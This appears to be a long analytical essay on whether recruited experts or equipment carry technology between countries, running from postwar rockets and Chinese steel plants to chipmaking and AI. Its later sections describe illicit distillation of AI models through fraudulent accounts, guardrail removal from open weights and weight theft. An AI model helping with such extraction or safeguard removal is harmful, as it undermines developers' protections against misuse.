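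On this evidence, a host country that also has the missiles and drawings may need outside experts for only about two years, long enough to learn to copy them. The Soviet Union had needed its Germans for about as long, from 1945 to 1947. However, China still had foreign-trained experts after 1960, because Qian and other Chinese engineers who had studied abroad stayed for the rest of their lives. The Shanghai exhibition describes the medium-range missile as a leap "from imitation to independent research and development". Krige calls this disingenuous, since nobody can separate what the designers had learned in America from what they worked out in China.

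### Did capacity and money matter more than the experts?

One explanation for these results is that they depended less on how good the experts were than on the host's absorptive capacity and on how much it was willing to spend. The cases line up roughly as follows:

| Host | Outside experts | Industry and money for the task | Result by about 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 75 to 90 at Vernon, some of them senior | Fair industry, little money before 1958 | Satellite in 1965, start of the Viking engine |
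| Britain | About 33 on rockets, few of them senior | Strong industry, little money for large rockets | Test rockets, satellite in 1971 |
| Egypt | About 35 at first, some of them senior | Little industry, scarce money | Missiles without working guidance |
| Argentina | Tank and about 60 others | Small aircraft industry, money ran out | Five prototypes |
| India | Tank and about 18 others | Small aircraft industry, steady money | 147 underpowered fighters |
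| China | Qian, and Soviet advisers for two years | Little industry, very high priority | Nuclear missile in 1966, satellite in 1970 |

The best evidence for the explanation comes from the host countries where the experts stayed the same but the funding changed. In 1949 the French government cancelled the large rocket that German engineers were developing at Vernon. Much the same engineers were there in the early 1960s, when the government paid for Diamant. Tank achieved more in India than in Argentina with less than a third as many Germans.

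But good engineers also preferred hosts with money and a serious project. Von Braun's group chose the Americans, and Bringer chose France over Britain, so more committed hosts tended to get better engineers. Commitment is also easy to infer from the outcome, because a programme that produced a rocket must have had enough money to do so. Commitment is a more convincing explanation for Britain, where the lack of a large project was already clear in 1946, before anyone could know how the recruits would perform.

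China fits the explanation worst. In 1955 it had much less industry than Britain or France and hardly any experience of large rockets, yet by 1966 it had a nuclear missile of its own. Its government gave the work very high priority, which fits the part of the explanation about money. But China also received the best outside help of any host in the table, since the Soviet engineers had recently built the missile they were teaching and brought examples of it. The quality of this help may explain China's success just as well as the priority does. The Soviet Union also gave China absorptive capacity by training its engineers and equipping its factories, but if capacity includes whatever the experts brought, it cannot be an alternative to the experts as an explanation.

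## Later tests of whether people or equipment carry an industry

When the Soviet advisers left China in the summer of 1960, some Chinese factories had received Soviet machines and training, some had received only the machines, and others were still waiting for both. These factories provide a better test of what experts add to equipment than the missile programmes do, because there were many factories and they had started out much alike.

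### Soviet machines with and without training

In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) followed 304 Chinese steel plants from 1949 to 2000. The plants belonged to the 156 Projects, a plan to build copies of whole Soviet factories in China, though the two governments eventually agreed on 139. The plan was worth about 45 percent of China's 1949 GDP, and almost half of the money went into steel.

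Each plant was supposed to receive modern Soviet machinery and blueprints, and Soviet experts who would stay three years on average. The experts taught engineers mathematics, physics, chemistry and planning methods. They also taught supervisors how to control quality and technicians how to run the machines.

Almost everything arrived late. Soviet factories could not keep up with orders, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment. The experts first had to learn to use machines that were new even in the Soviet Union, and their interpreters took longer than expected to learn Chinese. Then the Soviet government withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries, so each plant was left with whatever had arrived.

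Three of the plants, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were meant to be copies of the same blast-furnace plant in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The experts trained the workers at Baotou but had to go home before they got to Tangshan. Clark, a steel industry specialist who visited in the early 1960s, found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. Tangshan was just as modern, but its workers were copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and produced a lot of scrap. Taiyuan was still running on old Chinese equipment.

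The same pattern appears across the whole sample:

| What the plant received | Number of plants | Later performance |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery and training | 98 | About 20 percent above the machinery-only plants within 20 years, and about 50 percent after 40 |
| Machinery only | 91 | Better than plants with neither for six years, then a shrinking lead that had gone after 20 |
| Neither | 115 | The basis for comparison |

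The trained plants pulled ahead because they kept improving. In the 1960s and 1970s, when China had very little contact with foreign industry, only these plants made more high-quality steel, developed new processes and replaced their Soviet machines with modern ones. After China began to open its economy in 1978, they needed much less Western equipment than the machinery-only plants and exported more high-quality steel. Their suppliers and customers also became more productive. On all these measures of upgrading and trade, the plants that got only machinery did no better than those that got nothing.

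The machinery-only plants had hardware and at least some of the documents, so the comparison comes close to isolating the contribution of people. It cannot show what people would have achieved without machinery, because no plant received training alone. The training also covered much more than one process. Engineers who have learned physics and quality control can use later machines too, which may be why the benefit grew for decades after the teachers left. This is consistent with China's missile programme, where Soviet advisers stayed only two years and the engineers they had trained carried on.

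Statistics from a command economy deserve suspicion because managers had reason to exaggerate their output. Giorcelli and Li use internal reports that others in the industry checked, and it was hard for managers to report steel they hadn't made because another state firm was waiting for it. Giorcelli and Li add that after the Sino-Soviet split, Chinese officials were more likely to play down the benefits of Soviet help than to exaggerate them.

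A more serious worry is that officials may have sent experts first to the plants they thought most promising, in which case training would get the credit for advantages the plants already had. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The three groups of plants had similar characteristics and trends beforehand, and officials could not easily send an expert elsewhere, because he had usually learned to operate one particular set of machines. But the 304 plants belonged to only 20 industrial clusters, and a delay could affect several neighbouring plants at once, so the sample may contain fewer independent chance events than its size suggests.

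China also had Japanese engineers who had stayed in Manchuria after the war and trained young Chinese staff there. Once Soviet help increased, the authorities replaced them and forbade them to operate the new machines in case they were spies. Most had gone home by 1953. The Soviet Union was treating its German rocket engineers in much the same way at the time.

### German departments that lost scientists or buildings

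*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) examines the reverse case, university science departments that had lost people or buildings. After 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically suspect scientists. Some departments lost many of their staff and others lost nobody, depending on whom they employed. Allied bombing later destroyed some departments' buildings and spared others. Neither kind of loss had much to do with the quality of a department's earlier research, so Waldinger could treat both as rough experiments.

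Losing 10 percent of its human capital reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely departments differ. Losing 10 percent of its physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals persisted in the long run. Losing the most eminent scientists was especially damaging.

The rates of recovery differ partly because Germany rebuilt its laboratories after the war, but most of the dismissed scientists did not come back. The gap might have been smaller if the government had tried as hard to replace the scientists as the buildings. It is also odd to compare equal percentage losses, because replacing a tenth of a department's staff does not cost the same as replacing a tenth of its buildings.

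A bigger difficulty in applying Waldinger's result to industry is that rocket engineering depends more on equipment than the sciences of the 1930s did. Mathematicians could work in any room, and much of the chemistry and physics of the time needed only modest equipment, but rocket engineers need a test stand to find out whether an engine will explode. Physicists today who use particle accelerators also depend heavily on equipment, and a repeat of Waldinger's study in their field could well find that buildings and equipment matter more.

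To measure what the receiving country gained, researchers also have to follow the scientists there, because that gain can differ from the loss to the department they left.

### The refugee chemists

Many of the dismissed chemists went to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compares patenting by American inventors in these chemists' fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists, so that a general rise in American chemistry would not distort the result. The comparison covers 166 technology classes from 1920 to 1970, according to a summary of the paper for the Cato Institute. After the émigrés arrived, patenting by American inventors increased by 31 percent in their fields relative to the others.

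That figure could be too low or too high, because the refugees did not arrive at random. They needed visas and affidavits from American relatives, and many American universities were reluctant to hire Jews. Those who found positions may have ended up in the fields that interested American chemists least, in which case a simple comparison would understate their effect.

Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate using the earlier fields of all chemists the Nazis had dismissed, whether or not they reached America. The dismissals depended on ancestry and politics, not on the American job market. According to the news report *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014), this raises the estimate to about 70 percent. The method assumes that the dismissals affected American patents only through the refugees. But German firms in the same fields had lost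 good chemists, and American firms might have filled the gap even without the refugees. The assumption may therefore not be quite right, so the first estimate of 31 percent is safer to quote.

"German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention" uses the patent histories of more than 500,000 American inventors and finds that the émigrés increased patenting mainly by drawing new people into their fields. Chemists who already worked in those fields did not become much more productive. The gain therefore took years to appear and continued into the next generation. A government that keeps a hired expert away from young engineers loses most of this gain.

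Patents measure invention fairly well in chemistry, where firms usually patent what they invent, but poorly where work is secret. Moser points out that physics research was often classified and so never patented. The same method would miss most of the work of von Braun's group.

### What this implies for missiles

No comparable study of Paperclip seems to exist. Hagmann writes that historians still do not know exactly when its last successor program ended, and that nobody has worked systematically through the case files. He cites Neufeld's estimate that 6,000 to 7,000 specialists came from around the world, far more than the thousand or so Germans.

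Such a study would also need to separate the value of a recruit's special knowledge from the value of having an extra worker. Many American physicists left government laboratories for universities and companies after the war, and there were too few new graduates to replace them. At Fort Monmouth, the Signal Corps laboratory in New Jersey, 11 of the first 16 European recruits were still there about two decades later, in senior positions. They were clearly valuable employees, but some of them were probably doing work that an American could have done if the army had been able to find one.

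The chemists' experience is a better guide to the American rocket programme than to the Soviet one. The refugee chemists meant to stay, published openly and taught students. Von Braun's engineers could not publish much, but they too became citizens and worked beside young Americans. The Germans on Gorodomlya wanted to go home and had little contact with the Soviet engineers who were designing the real missiles. An estimate based on willing immigrants is therefore best treated as an upper limit for deported experts.

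The steel plants resemble a missile programme more closely than a university does, because they combined heavy equipment, state control and foreign instructors. But steelmaking was an old industry with established methods. A plant could benefit from its training for forty years, whereas the V-2 was obsolete in less than ten. In a field that changes this fast, trainees have to start inventing almost immediately, and only a country with enough able engineers can benefit.

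### Liang Mong-song and the contract chipmakers

Liang Mong-song is a well-known recruit in the semiconductor industry. He spent 17 years at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest maker of chips for other firms, and became one of its leading research directors. He left in 2009, taught at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung, and officially joined Samsung in 2011.

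TSMC sued Liang, and an analysis it commissioned for the case found that Samsung's manufacturing process had become more like TSMC's with each generation of chips. In August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung was already mass-producing its 14-nanometre generation of chips, some months before TSMC began making its equivalent. Samsung also had thousands of engineers and some of the best factories in the world, so it is impossible to say how much of its lead it owed to Liang.

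Liang's next move is more informative because his new employer was much weaker. In October 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, the largest chipmaker in mainland China, which began volume production at 14 nanometres in late 2019. In December 2020 he threatened to resign over the appointment of another executive. He wrote in his letter that he and a team of more than 2,000 engineers had developed everything from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years, and that a normal company would have needed ten. In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, reported that SMIC's 7-nanometre chips were on the market.

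Liang was arguing for his own importance, but SMIC did make the chips. TSMC had reached the same two stages in 2015 and 2018, so SMIC was roughly four years behind at each. SMIC had also been about four years behind when it began making 28-nanometre chips in 2015, before it hired him. Liang did not close the gap, but he may have kept it from growing while the technology became harder, which would be a considerable achievement.

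SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips with older printing machines, exposing the same layer several times to get finer lines. The method is slow and wastes more chips. TSMC had also started this way, then switched to a newer type of machine. SMIC had ordered one but never received it.

### Building an extreme-ultraviolet machine

The newer machine prints circuits with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength allows finer patterns. Lasers hit drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn them into a plasma at about 200,000 °C, which gives off the light. Mirrors then direct it onto the silicon. A machine weighs about 180 tons and costs around $250 million. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes them, and the United States has pressed it since 2018 not to sell them to China.

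Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a Chinese attempt to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. A team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype in early 2025. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. It filled almost a whole factory floor because the team, after failing to match the size of ASML's machine, built a much larger one to get more power.

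The recruits included recently retired engineers born in China, who had the knowledge and fewer professional ties to hold them back. Since 2019 China had been offering semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. One engineer received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus, and in the laboratory he recognised former colleagues who were also using false names. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, went to a state optics institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

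Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The claim is plausible, although both sources were anonymous and insiders may well overrate their colleagues. The project also bought parts from old ASML machines through auctions and intermediaries, and used restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates took parts apart and reassembled them, and anyone who successfully reassembled a part got a bonus. A camera over each desk recorded their work in an attempt to turn know-how into documents.

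The project also had proof that the machine was possible. Jeff Koch, an analyst who used to work at ASML, said China was not starting from zero, because commercial EUV already existed. ASML had a working prototype in 2001 but did not reach commercial chip production until 2019. The Chinese government set a target of working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Even the later date would be only five years after the Chinese prototype. The two timelines are not quite comparable, since getting a few working chips out of a prototype is much easier than selling a machine that a factory can run all day.

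The main obstacle in 2025 was the optics. ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, and each takes months to make. A former ASML engineer knows what the mirrors must do and how to fit them into the machine, but has probably never made one. A Chinese institute in Changchun got the prototype working by finding a way to feed EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of refinement. The V-2's gyroscopes had delayed Soviet engineers in much the same way.

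The US Army moved 400 scientists and their families from Jena, Zeiss's home town, to Heidenheim in the American zone before Soviet troops took over the town. Hagmann notes that a few former Zeiss employees went on to the United States under Paperclip. Others stayed in the area and started the western Zeiss company at nearby Oberkochen, where ASML's mirrors now come from.

By late 2026 the Chinese machine had made little visible progress towards production. In August, James (2026) still described it as a prototype that had made no chips (*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). In October, Jo (2026) concluded that China was still far behind ASML in EUV (*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

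A separate project illustrates how hard it is to produce the light. That same month, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a 15-watt EUV light source with about 90 percent Chinese components. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put it three to five years from mass production and named output power and long-term stability as the main problems. ASML's commercial machines use sources of 250 watts or more. At 15 watts, a factory would have to expose each wafer for far longer and could never make enough chips to pay for the machine. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* adds that a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. The start-up dates from 2024, so it reached 15 watts quickly, but ASML took many years to complete the last steps to a reliable commercial source.

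China may also have obtained a complete EUV machine. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Department of Commerce told ASML in June 2026 that it suspected one had reached the country. ASML denied ever having shipped one there (Shilov, 2026, *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*). Both claims could be true if another owner passed a machine on, but nobody has published evidence of this. A complete machine would help the engineers in Shenzhen to measure and compare parts, but they could not learn from it how Zeiss polishes a mirror.

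Progress on the previous generation of machines, which use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, shows how slow the work can be. The most advanced kind shines the light through a film of water. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that a Shanghai company had begun producing this kind for delivery to major Chinese chipmakers in 2026. ASML sold its first about twenty years earlier. James puts Chinese lithography output at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML, although Chinese companies were selling plenty of equipment for other steps in chipmaking, such as etching. ASML still made roughly 16 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2026, so Chinese chipmakers evidently still needed the foreign machines they were allowed to buy.

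### Hiring AI researchers

AI companies have paid far more for experts than any government paid for rocket engineers. The clearest example is Meta, the owner of Facebook. In April 2025 it released Llama 4, a family of AI models that disappointed many users. Meta had thousands of engineers and one of the world's largest collections of AI chips, but its management decided that it lacked the right people.

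In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, replied that only a few people in senior roles could expect such sums and that the offers were not simply signing bonuses. Over the summer Meta hired more than a dozen researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, had helped create ChatGPT and became the laboratory's chief scientist.

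The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It was much better than Llama 4 and came close to the best models of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The recruits built it in about ten months. Unlike von Braun's group at Fort Bliss, they could start at once because the computers, data and money were already there.

Meta's experience is some evidence for hiring people, because the company had plenty of equipment before the recruits came and got better results afterwards. But it was also buying more chips and reorganising its research during the same months, and the whole industry was learning how to train better models, so some improvement would have come anyway.

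Google had made a similar purchase in 2024. It paid about $2.7 billion in a deal with the start-up Character.AI, largely to get back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the design behind most language models. He became one of the technical leaders of Google's Gemini models, which were among the best in the world by the following spring. But Google already had a strong team and its own chips, and many other people worked on Gemini.

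The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best counterexample. Its models came close to the leading American ones in January 2025, although it had not hired famous researchers from abroad. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers named on its papers had never left China to study or work. DeepSeek could learn a great deal from published research and other companies' models, so it needed able engineers of its own but not the people who had done the original work. In this respect it resembles the Soviet rocket program more than the American one.

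An employer also cannot be sure of keeping the experts it hires. Several of Meta's recruits left within weeks, and at least two went back to OpenAI. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in 2025 mainly on the reputation of its staff. One co-founder left for Meta that October, and two others returned to OpenAI in January 2026. When so many people move between so few companies, a new method is unlikely to remain one company's advantage for long. This helps companies that are behind, but an expensive recruit's knowledge may soon be available for less money.

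### Limits on leaving

In 1946 the Soviet government could forcibly move experts by train, and the American government could keep them in a village without a laboratory. Governments and companies now rely mostly on contracts, courts and travel rules to control where experts work.

A non-compete clause bars someone from working for a rival for a set time after leaving. Courts in California, where most of the large American AI companies are based, will not enforce one against an ordinary employee. This is a large part of why researchers there can change jobs so easily. In Britain such clauses can be valid, and according to press reports in 2025, Google DeepMind kept some departing staff in London from joining competitors for up to a year while still paying them. AI advances so quickly that rivals may have overtaken what a researcher knows by the end of that year.

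American companies can still sue over trade secrets. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI accused a former engineer of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI, and a month later it sued OpenAI. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing documents about the company's AI supercomputers while he was building a business in China. Such cases usually concern copied files, because a court can see who downloaded what. It is much harder to prove that someone has used a skill that belongs to a former employer, and most judges would be reluctant to stop a person from using general experience.

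Governments have gone further where they see a threat to national security. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a licence to do so, and within days American equipment makers were withdrawing staff from China. Taiwan told recruitment companies in 2021 to stop advertising jobs located in mainland China. In 2022 it introduced prison terms of up to 12 years for passing key technologies to China, and people who have worked on such technologies with government funding need permission to travel there. The Dutch government is preparing rules that would require research institutions to screen people who want access to sensitive technology.

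China now restricts travel by its own experts as well. According to press reports in early 2025, officials advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States, and DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. In March 2026 there were reports that China had stopped two founders of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, from leaving while it examined the company's sale to Meta. A travel ban prevents experts from taking jobs abroad, but it also keeps them away from foreign colleagues and may discourage experts already abroad from returning.

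Laws of this kind work best while the expert or his property is still within reach. Taiwan's highest court ruled against Liang only after Samsung's new chips were in production. ASML requires its employees to sign confidentiality agreements, but Reuters found that European privacy law limits how well it can track former employees, and that the agreements are hard to enforce abroad. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer whom it had accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continues to operate in Beijing with support from the Chinese government.

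## Copying AI systems in place of hiring experts, 2023 to 2026

Contracts and travel bans can keep an engineer from joining a rival, but a trained AI model is a file that can be copied. The file consists mainly of the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run copies of the model. If models hold much of what good engineers know, a latecomer might copy one and need fewer recruits.

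### Four routes to a model's abilities

The simplest way to copy an AI system is to download it. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. A developer cannot take back published weights, and anyone who downloads them can change them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can also remove the guardrails, the refusals that developers train into a model so that it will not help with dangerous work. The download usually does not include the training data, and it never includes the experience of the people who made the model. The recipient can therefore use the model immediately but may have little idea how to build the next one.

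A latecomer can also pay to send questions over the internet to a model on its owner's computers. This gives the customer the owner's latest public model without buying chips, which may be enough for many engineering problems. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that military researchers used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to write tools for suppressing Taiwan's air defences. However, the owner can refuse a request, record it or close the account, and Anthropic does not sell access in China.

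Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes two uses of a stronger model's output. A developer can collect good answers for its own model to imitate, or have the stronger model produce tens of thousands of practice tasks on which the weaker one improves by trial and error. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they dispute whether it is acceptable to distil a competitor's model without permission.

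The Chinese company DeepSeek measured the effect of distillation in its 2025 paper on R1, a model trained to reason step by step. Its researchers trained one copy of a smaller open model, with 32 billion weights, by letting it practise on problems with checkable answers. They trained another copy on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1. The first copy solved 47 percent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, and the second, distilled copy solved 73 percent. The researchers added that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger starting models and more large-scale practice. Distillation is therefore a good way to catch up with the model that supplies the answers, but not an obvious way to overtake it.

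Distillation is also selective. A developer that trains its model on a million answers about programming gets a model that is better at programming, but probably not much better at metallurgy. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, warned in a memo that foreign companies could use distillation to release products that seem comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A model can match another on these standard tests and still be weaker at tasks the tests don't cover.

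A latecomer that stole a model's weights would gain everything the model can do, including abilities the owner has not yet released to customers. It would still lack the training data, the owner's later improvements and the people who know how the model was built.

### Accusations and replies

According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Chinese Rival DeepSeek Distilled US AI Models*, OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It raised them formally in February 2026, in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Arámburo, who saw the memo, quote OpenAI's complaint about "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories.

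Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies had concentrated on Claude's strongest abilities, such as programming and using software tools. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce group, of the largest such campaign it had yet seen (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). *Tom's Hardware* puts the number of Alibaba's queries at 151 million.

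The American government then took up the accusations. In July 2026 Kratsios said that Moonshot had covertly distilled American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make its new model Kimi K3. In September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and said that it considerably shortened development. At the end of the month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

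China's commerce ministry replied that the American charges had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese AI company's research institute, who called distillation common practice and accused Anthropic of kicking away the ladder. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites other critics, who said that nobody holds a copyright in a model's output and that the White House had given no evidence.

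Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, answered the accusation by joking that the company deserved a Guinness world record for training a frontier model in fifteen days, since Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 came out on 15 July. He is right that nobody could have built K3 mainly from Fable 5's answers in that time. But the accusation covered American models in general, and a developer can add another model's answers late in training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

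Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, because only the American companies hold the account records. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument, since it has long supported controls on exporting advanced chips to China and uses the distillation campaigns to argue that these controls work better than the progress of Chinese models suggests. Still, the Chinese companies are unlikely to have paid for millions of answers from Claude if they were gaining nothing from them. It is harder to judge how much their models improved. The number of exchanges is a poor measure by itself, because an exchange may be a long worked solution or a single line, but DeepSeek's own experiment shows that fewer than a million good examples can make a large difference.

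### How far behind the open models are

A latecomer that only downloaded the best published weights would be some months behind the leading companies. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. It compares when an open-weight model reaches a given score with when a closed model, whose owner does not publish the weights, first reached it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds separate comparisons for hacking skills and for reasoning about furniture assembly. *Semafor* gives figures from a British government institute, and *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have questions that are not public.

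| Ability tested | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General index, earlier estimate | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
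| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The private tests are probably the better guide. Developers can train a model towards a public test, either deliberately or because its questions appear in the training data, and a company that is behind has more reason to do so. A distilled model would also tend to do best on the kinds of question its developer had collected answers for. All these comparisons leave out models that a company uses internally but has not released, so the gap to the leader's best model is even larger.

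A lag of months can matter in AI because models change much faster than rockets did, though even ten months is short compared with the Soviet Union's six years with the V-2 or the four years by which China's largest chipmaker trailed TSMC. The best score on Epoch AI's furniture test, in which models reason about 60 photographs taken during three builds, rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. At a steady pace, a seven-month lag would amount to about 36 percentage points, which could be the difference between a useful assistant and one that is usually wrong.

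### Stolen weights

There seems to be no public record of anyone stealing a leading company's best model weights, only of smaller leaks. In early 2023 Meta offered its model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week someone with permission to use the weights had posted them publicly. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its older models had been leaked by an employee of a customer who had permission to use it.

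In another case, an intruder obtained know-how but no model weights. According to *The New York Times*, someone got into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI in 2023 and took details about the design of its technology, but did not reach the systems on which the company builds its models. Engineers' discussions of recent failures may be valuable to a competitor that already has its own engineers.

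The standard study of the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They list 38 kinds of attack and define five levels of security. The lowest would stop an amateur, and the highest would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They judge that protection against such states would take much more investment over several years. Among other measures, they recommend that companies keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them.

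The size of the file that holds a model's weights gives some protection, since a very large transfer takes time and is easier to notice. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun to limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. It also said these protections were not designed to stop a state that specifically targeted it.

A company knows when an engineer leaves, but it might not discover a theft of its model weights for a long time, because the original weights would still be in place and work exactly as before.

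### What a copy needs to run

Anyone who copies a model's weights still needs chips to run them. The Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in November 2026, building on an earlier model with 750 billion weights. Stored at one byte each, these weights take up 750 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them can hold the model with some memory left for it to run. Z.AI's planned GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion weights and would need at least 22 such chips for a single copy. A university can afford that many, but a government that wanted the equivalent of a large engineering staff would have to run many copies and would need a data centre.

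Developing a competitive model takes far more chips than running one. Distillation reduces the number needed, but the developer still needs many to train its own model on the answers it collects. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as approaching the leading American systems with comparatively limited computing resources, but also reports allegations that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia hardware to make it.

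Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China, which let them use the chips without importing them. On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences to supply them with large amounts of this computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need at least twelve if it loses all its overseas computing.

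If each new model were as big an advance as the last, Moonshot would then be progressing at half its former rate. If it started four months behind and the leaders kept their pace, after a year it would have made six months' progress at the old rate while the leaders made twelve. It would be ten months behind, and the lag would keep growing by six months a year. This is only an illustration, since Moonshot might make larger advances at longer intervals or find ways to do more with the chips it has left.

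The same article gives the best evidence that distillation mattered. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to one person with knowledge of the matter. The new chip rule could delay the release into 2027. The source is anonymous, and a company that is late may prefer to blame its rivals. But if Z.AI's engineers could easily have replaced the American models' answers with their own work, the safeguards should not have delayed the release.

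A latecomer that relies on copying has two suppliers that can cut it off. The German rocket engineers working for the Americans or Soviets needed nothing more from Germany once they had their papers and a stock of parts, but a company that distils an AI model has to go back to the original model for every new generation.

### A copied model and a recruited engineer

When von Braun went to Texas, the Soviet Union could no longer hire him. Part of Paperclip's purpose was to deny experts to the Soviets, and the American government preferred that some recruits sit idle rather than work for them. Copying an AI model, by contrast, leaves its owner able to keep using and improving the original, though the owner may lose customers to a cheaper imitation. In this respect, copying weights resembles microfilming a German firm's files, which, as O'Reagan pointed out, left the firm with everything it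 knew. A government that wants to hold a rival back therefore needs another method, and at present the main one is restricting chips.

A model's greatest advantage over recruited experts is that it can be copied. The US Army could not duplicate the 127 people in von Braun's group. Someone with a 750-billion-weight model and 10,000 H200 chips could run 1,250 copies, each on eight chips. If each copy handled 30 tasks at once, a modest assumption for these chips, 37,500 tasks would be in progress at any moment, day and night. Each copy's training would also have covered metallurgy, chemistry and control theory, so a buyer would not have to find a separate expert for each field.

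However, thousands of copies share the same weights and therefore the same gaps. If one copy is wrong about how a valve behaves in extreme cold, the others probably are too, so having them check each other will catch careless slips more reliably than shared errors. At Cuxhaven, the British could check two separate groups of Germans against each other. A latecomer could do something similar with models from different developers, provided they had not all been distilled from the same model.

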